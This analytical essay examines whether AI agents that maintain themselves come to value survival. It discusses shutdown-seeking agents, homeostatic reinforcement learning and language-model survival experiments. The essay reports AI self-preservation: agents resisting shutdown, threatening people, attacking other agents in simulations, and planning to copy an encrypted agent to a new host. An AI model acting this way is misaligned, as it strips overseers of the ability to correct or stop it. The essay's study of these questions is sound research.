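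Cullen's agents move around a grid collecting coins and can press a button that makes the game longer. In Thorstad's version of the task, a game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. An ordinary reward-seeking agent presses the button if this lets it reach more coins, and a survival agent would press it even if there were no coins. Cullen's trained agents choose at random between a short game and a long one, then collect as many coins as they can. Thorstad objects that this makes them less useful, because they would sometimes choose the short game no matter how many coins they could collect in the long one.

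In *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose building agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such an agent has no reason to protect itself for its own sake, or to gather more resources than it needs to get shut down.

An agent that wants to be shut down can still be harmful, because Thornley's theorem predicts that it will try to get someone to press the shutdown button. If it can reach the button itself, it will shut down at once without doing any useful work. To get work from it, its designers have to keep the button out of its reach and offer to press it in return for the work. The agent will then do the work only if this is the best way to get shut down, and threatening people might be quicker.

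The drives also depend on how long the agent wants to be off. An agent that wants only to be off at the next step has no reason to care what happens afterwards, but one that wants to stay off forever has a reason to prevent anyone from restarting it. This could lead it to destroy its backups or disable the people who might use them.

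## Whether the difference lasts once a self-maintaining agent can plan

The bacterium rebuilds its own body and the foraging robot compares possible futures, but neither does both. A system that did both would be subject to a constitutive norm and would also choose between outcomes. People and many other animals are like this, and some researchers are trying to build machines that are. If every such system acquires survival as a final goal, the second view is true only of simple organisms, and the arguments about instrumental goals apply to any self-maintaining agent that is intelligent enough.

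### From a norm to a represented objective

The argument that planning turns the norm into a goal has four premises.

1. A self-maintaining system ceases to exist unless it acts in certain ways.
2. A system that plans predicts the results of its possible actions and chooses by comparing them.
3. To predict well, a self-maintaining planner has to include itself in its model, because what it can do later depends on the state of its body.
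4. The planner is absent from some of the futures it predicts, and if it treated those as no worse than the others, it would soon choose one.

The self-maintaining planners that last must therefore compare futures by whether they are in them, and the constitutive norm has become a represented objective.

*Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents* (2026) distinguishes a survival agent from one that maximises some other reward and survives in order to collect it, though the two can behave alike.

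A planner can avoid death well enough to last for some time whether or not survival is its final goal. Suppose its final goal is to eat, and it scores futures by the number of meals in them. It will rank a future in which it dies tomorrow very low, because that future contains few meals. But if one field offers a meal per step with a 1% risk of death, and another offers two meals per step with a 1.5% risk, it can expect 99 meals in the first and about 131 in the second. It will choose the second, although it can expect to live only 66 more steps there instead of 99.

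### Planning for other things

*The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) gives a reason to expect planners of this second kind even among self-maintaining systems. On its enactive account, an organism's stable patterns of perceiving and moving also sustain themselves, and they bring norms beyond staying alive. People also care about many things that come from their culture. A smoker who plans a trip to the shop before it closes is keeping up a self-sustaining pattern, and her planning makes her less likely to survive.

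A planner with many concerns can settle conflicts between them without a common measure. A defender of the argument could argue that it needs some way to settle them, and that survival is the obvious measure. But *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes a model by Dulberg and colleagues in which separate sub-agents each learn to meet one need and then compete over what to do next. This division made the whole system more efficient in complex environments.

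Some planners clearly represent their own survival. People buy carbon monoxide alarms even though they can't smell the gas and may never have encountered it, which is hard to explain unless they foresee that it could kill them. But they may want to live partly for the sake of their children or their work. The argument makes it likely that a sophisticated self-maintaining planner will represent its survival, but not that it will value survival for its own sake.

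### Goals that change as the agent learns

The argument also assumes that a planner's plans serve a fixed final goal. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) disputes this for agents with a general understanding of the world. The usual case for preserving goals, which Totschnig calls the "finality argument", is that an agent judges any change by its present goal.

One of Totschnig's objections is that an agent understands its goal in terms of its beliefs about the world, so the goal can shift as the agent learns. For example, an AI that wants as many paper clips as possible has to decide whether an object still counts as a paper clip when there is no paper left and nobody to clip it. Technical definitions don't remove the difficulty, because they depend on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. A goal that mentioned "vital force", a concept biology has abandoned, would puzzle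 anyone who adopted it today.

"Survival" is at least as open to reinterpretation as "paper clip." When Hao and Ho trained language models to identify with their weights or with a running instance, the training changed which events the models treated as threats. An agent that learned more about its own workings might make a similar change without retraining.

Totschnig also argues that a general intelligence would know what goals are. It would understand that a goal has no force unless some value supports it, and would adopt only goals with such support. Totschnig expects the agent to change its original goal whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or the agent's own will. This objection is weaker than the one about meaning. An agent could understand that philosophers consider its goal groundless and still pursue it, unless it already gave weight to such judgments.

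If Totschnig is right, a self-maintaining planner could acquire a survival goal and later give it up. But reflection could also lead the agent to adopt survival as a final goal. While looking for a value to support its goals, it might notice the norm it is already subject to and conclude that its own continuation is what makes anything good or bad for it. Its ability to plan would not be enough to explain why it adopted that goal.

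### Rewards for staying near a set point

Homeostatic reinforcement learning is the best-developed method for building artificial agents around staying viable. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer decides what counts as a reward. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, instead defined reward by the state of the agent's body, in a model of how animals learn to meet their needs. Each bodily variable, such as temperature or blood sugar, has a set point. The agent's "drive" is its distance from the set points, and its reward is the reduction in drive:

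D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

reward = D(H) − D(H + K)

Here H is the state of the body, hᵢ is the value of variable i, hᵢ* is its set point, and K is the change that an outcome produces. The exponents n and m control how quickly drive grows as the variables move away from their set points. When both are 2, drive is the straight-line distance between the body's state and the set points.

Suppose a robot is 3 units of charge below its set point and 4 degrees too hot. Its drive is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Gaining 3 units of charge would lower the drive to 4, for a reward of 1. Cooling by 4 degrees would lower it to 3, for a reward of 2, so the robot should cool down first. Gaining 3 units of charge would then lower the drive to 0, for a reward of 3. Another 3 units would take the robot past its set point and raise the drive back to 3, for a reward of −3, so the robot stops charging.

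The method works only if the agent discounts the future. Without discounting, the rewards along any path add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. A robot that goes straight from a drive of 5 to 0 collects 5, and so does one that first lets its drive rise to 9, since −4 + 9 = 5. If each step counts for 10% less than the one before, the direct route is still worth 5, but the detour is worth only −4 + 0.9 × 9 = 4.1. Keramati and Gutkin proved that, with discounting, the policy that earns the most reward also has the smallest discounted total of deviations from the set points. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) later derived the same reward from a more general theory.

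A self-maintaining agent can act before anything has gone wrong. Keramati and Gutkin modelled an experiment in which animals received ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after the same signal every day. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the signal came without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. The simulated agents learned the same anticipatory response from the reward alone.

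The agents also learned to avoid extreme states without finding out that such states are lethal. One simulated agent began 30 units from its set point and could move one unit in either direction on each trial. In a million trials, it never went more than 40 units from the set point. Long runs of outward steps were unlikely to begin with, and each outward step brought a punishment that made the agent less likely to repeat it.

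These results support the reply that a self-maintaining agent can look ahead without representing survival. They also show that a set point is only a stand-in for survival. The hungry bird from the energy-budget rule has 3 units of energy and can survive the night only by gambling on 0 or 10 more instead of accepting a sure 5. Suppose its set point is 13 and its drive is the square of its distance from that. The sure option leaves it with a drive of 25 at dusk, and the gamble with an average of 50. If it chooses the option with the lower average drive at dusk, it will take the sure 5 units and die in the night.

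Real animals seem to rely on stand-ins too. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals like saccharine, which has no calories, because its taste makes them overestimate how much it will reduce their drive. They also modelled an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to work a key for water in the mouth but not for the same water delivered straight to the stomach. Taste can't be the whole explanation, though, because in later work cited by Yoshida and colleagues, mice learned to prefer fluids that rehydrated them.

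In all these simulations, the designers wrote the set points into the reward, but not survival. The norm didn't come from the agents' own nature, because a simulated body is a list of numbers that the computer maintains whatever the agent does.

### An agent with a starving partner

An experiment on helping allows a more direct comparison between the two goals. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, simulated an agent that has food and a partner that has none. Each one's energy is either High or Low, and High has a 10% chance of dropping to Low at each step. At every step the agent either eats or passes food to its partner. If either stays at Low for ten steps in a row, the run ends for both. Otherwise it can last 2,000 steps.

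An agent that wanted to last as long as possible would feed its partner often enough to keep the run going. Agents rewarded only for their own energy rarely did so, even when they could observe their partner's energy level, and their runs stayed short. When Yoshida and Man added half of the partner's drive to the agent's own, agents with the same kind of network learned to share, and their runs became long. In a harder version, the agent had to carry food along a corridor and infer its partner's state from outward signs. Pairs lasted about 350 steps when the agent only inferred its partner's state, and 2,100 to 2,800 steps when the partner's drive also counted as its own.

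The agents could therefore keep the run going but had little reason to. A homeostatic agent loses almost nothing when a run ends, because its rewards for reducing drive and its penalties for increasing it roughly cancel out over time. Yoshida and Man didn't test an agent that scored a point for every step, and such an agent might also have been slow to discover that sharing helps. Still, this is good evidence that maintaining oneself and wanting to continue are different objectives, even for an agent that can learn.

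### From vulnerability to control

*The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) tries to derive an agent's drives from what the agent is. It starts with two conditions named after ideas in Martin Heidegger's philosophy. "Being-in-the-world" means that the agent's sensors, moving parts and rule for choosing actions are all part of the environment, so events there can change them. "Being-towards-death" means that, unless it spends energy to prevent this, the agent drifts toward states in which it can no longer do anything.

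From these conditions they derive two drives. A homeostatic drive leads the agent to minimise its chance of ending up in such a state, and a second drive leads it to keep as much control over its future as possible. They measure control as "empowerment", which in a deterministic world is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach within its horizon.

Even the homeostatic drive doesn't follow from vulnerability alone. A sandcastle is part of its environment and drifts toward collapse, but does nothing to prevent this. To account for the drive, Christov-Moore and colleagues use Spinoza's idea that each thing strives to persevere. They are right that an agent acting on this striving will have to protect itself, but they assume the striving instead of explaining it.

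The argument for the second drive also infers too much. Christov-Moore and colleagues point out that a dead agent has zero empowerment, since nothing it does makes a difference, and infer that more empowerment generally means more safety. But the premise shows only that an agent has to exist to have options. Suppose the foraging robot can live in a shed with a charger, where it can reach 4 positions and is in no danger, or in an open field, where it can reach 64 positions but has a 1% chance of dying at each step. Its empowerment is 2 bits in the shed and nearly 6 in the field, but a survival agent would stay in the shed.

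The inference is stronger when dangers are varied and hard to predict. When the robot doesn't know whether it will next face a flood, a thief or a broken charger, having many options makes it more likely to survive. Christov-Moore and colleagues make their claim especially for open-ended environments and long horizons. They also give examples of people trading control for safety, such as going to sleep or spending their savings on a medical procedure they need. A survival agent should therefore pursue control as an instrumental goal in some environments and up to a point, which is a different objective from maximising control.

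Some of the evidence they cite supports the opposite inference, from a drive for variety to self-preservation. In work on the "maximum occupancy principle", agents received no reward for surviving and maximised the variety of their future actions and states. They explored freely when they had enough energy and went straight to food when they were low, because a dead agent has no future actions or states. This doesn't show that an agent that starts with self-preservation will come to want variety.

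Christov-Moore and colleagues hope that vulnerable agents will come to care for others by extending what they maintain to include others' needs. But in the result they cite from Yoshida and Man, agents helped a partner only after the designers had made the partner's needs part of the agent's own. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a drive to persist might resist shutdown, but think a powerful agent with no stake in the world could be more dangerous.

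### Language models on a budget

Language models can already plan, so researchers have begun to put them in situations where they must keep themselves running. The *OpenLife* project ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, until mid-June 2026, using models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each model call drew on the agent's budget, and the researchers counted an empty budget as death.

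The agents started with a fixed balance of $600, and none earned enough to keep going before the money ran out. From 9 May the researchers kept them running with a basic income of $15 a day. Around day 79, an agent called sami published a book of its own essays, and on day 85 a stranger bought a copy for $5. This was the first money any of the agents had earned on its own.

The researchers built survival into both the agents' budget and their prompt. The agents' underlying software had included an instruction that they had no independent goals and should not pursue self-preservation, replication or resources. In late April the researchers removed this instruction and told the agents that they were "artificial life, living in the real world". The agents then sent far more unprompted messages. The researchers accept that they can't separate emergent behaviour from the effects of the new wording.

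The agents also didn't need to maintain themselves the way a cell does. An agent that ran out of money would stop, but its model and memory files wouldn't decay, so someone could restart it by topping up the budget. It resembles Nave's electricity control centre in this respect.

The agents did some things that look like planning for survival, such as designing a scheme to move an encrypted copy of an agent to a new host after its old one had failed. But one agent composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and the researchers found that models that were good at solving assigned problems were much worse at finding problems whose solution would keep them running. Part of the reason was that many websites blocked automated users. Even so, being able to plan and needing money did not make these agents effective at pursuing their own survival.

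### Language models in survival simulations

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, tested eight models as agents in a simulated 30-by-30 grid with scattered food. Agents used 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, and gained 50 from each piece of food. In the prompt, the researchers told the agents that they would die if their energy fell below zero and that they could kill other agents for their energy, but didn't tell them to survive.

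In one test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared energy in 83% of trials. All the percentages are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests that each model had only about six trials.

Masumori and Ikegami then added one sentence telling the agents they were players in a simulation game. GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped attacking, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still attacked in half of its trials. Masumori and Ikegami take GPT-4o's change as a sign that its earlier attacks reflected a real survival instinct. But the added sentence didn't change the rules about energy and death, so an agent whose final goal was to last in that world should have attacked as often as before. A simpler explanation is that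 GPT-4o did what seemed to fit the kind of situation described.

In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure and warned them that poison on the path would soon kill them. Three models that had always complied when the path was safe complied in only a third of these trials, but GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied every time. The refusals are weak evidence of a survival goal, because an agent that cared only about the treasure might also turn back if it expected to die before reaching it.

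The simulation also let agents spend energy on reproducing, not just on staying alive. When food was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to. Reproducing took 150 units of energy, and most agents did it almost as soon as they had enough. An agent whose only goal was its own survival would have kept the energy.

In these tests, the prompt included the death rule but no instruction to survive. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models learned to act this way from human writing, which is full of reasoning about staying alive. If so, the behaviour came from training data and not from a need to maintain themselves, since nothing happens to a model when its character in a simulation dies.

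The exact wording of the prompt matters so much that studies need to vary it. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) ran 570 simulations with 11 models to study whether agents would harm humans to preserve themselves, but it gave every agent the same default prompt, so it can't show how much the wording affected the results.

Looking inside the models could help. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) put a model in charge of a company's financial records under threat of shutdown. The paper linked the model's misbehaviour to a "persona vector", a pattern of internal activity associated with a character trait, in this case self-preservation. This is some evidence that models represent self-preservation. To show that they represent it as an objective, researchers would also have to find that models use this representation to compare outcomes across different situations.

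Experiments in which models resist shutdown during an assigned task don't settle the question, because the task already gives the model a reason to keep running. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) adds that the studies it reviewed can't yet distinguish even instrumental self-preservation from simpler responses to how the researchers set up the scenario.
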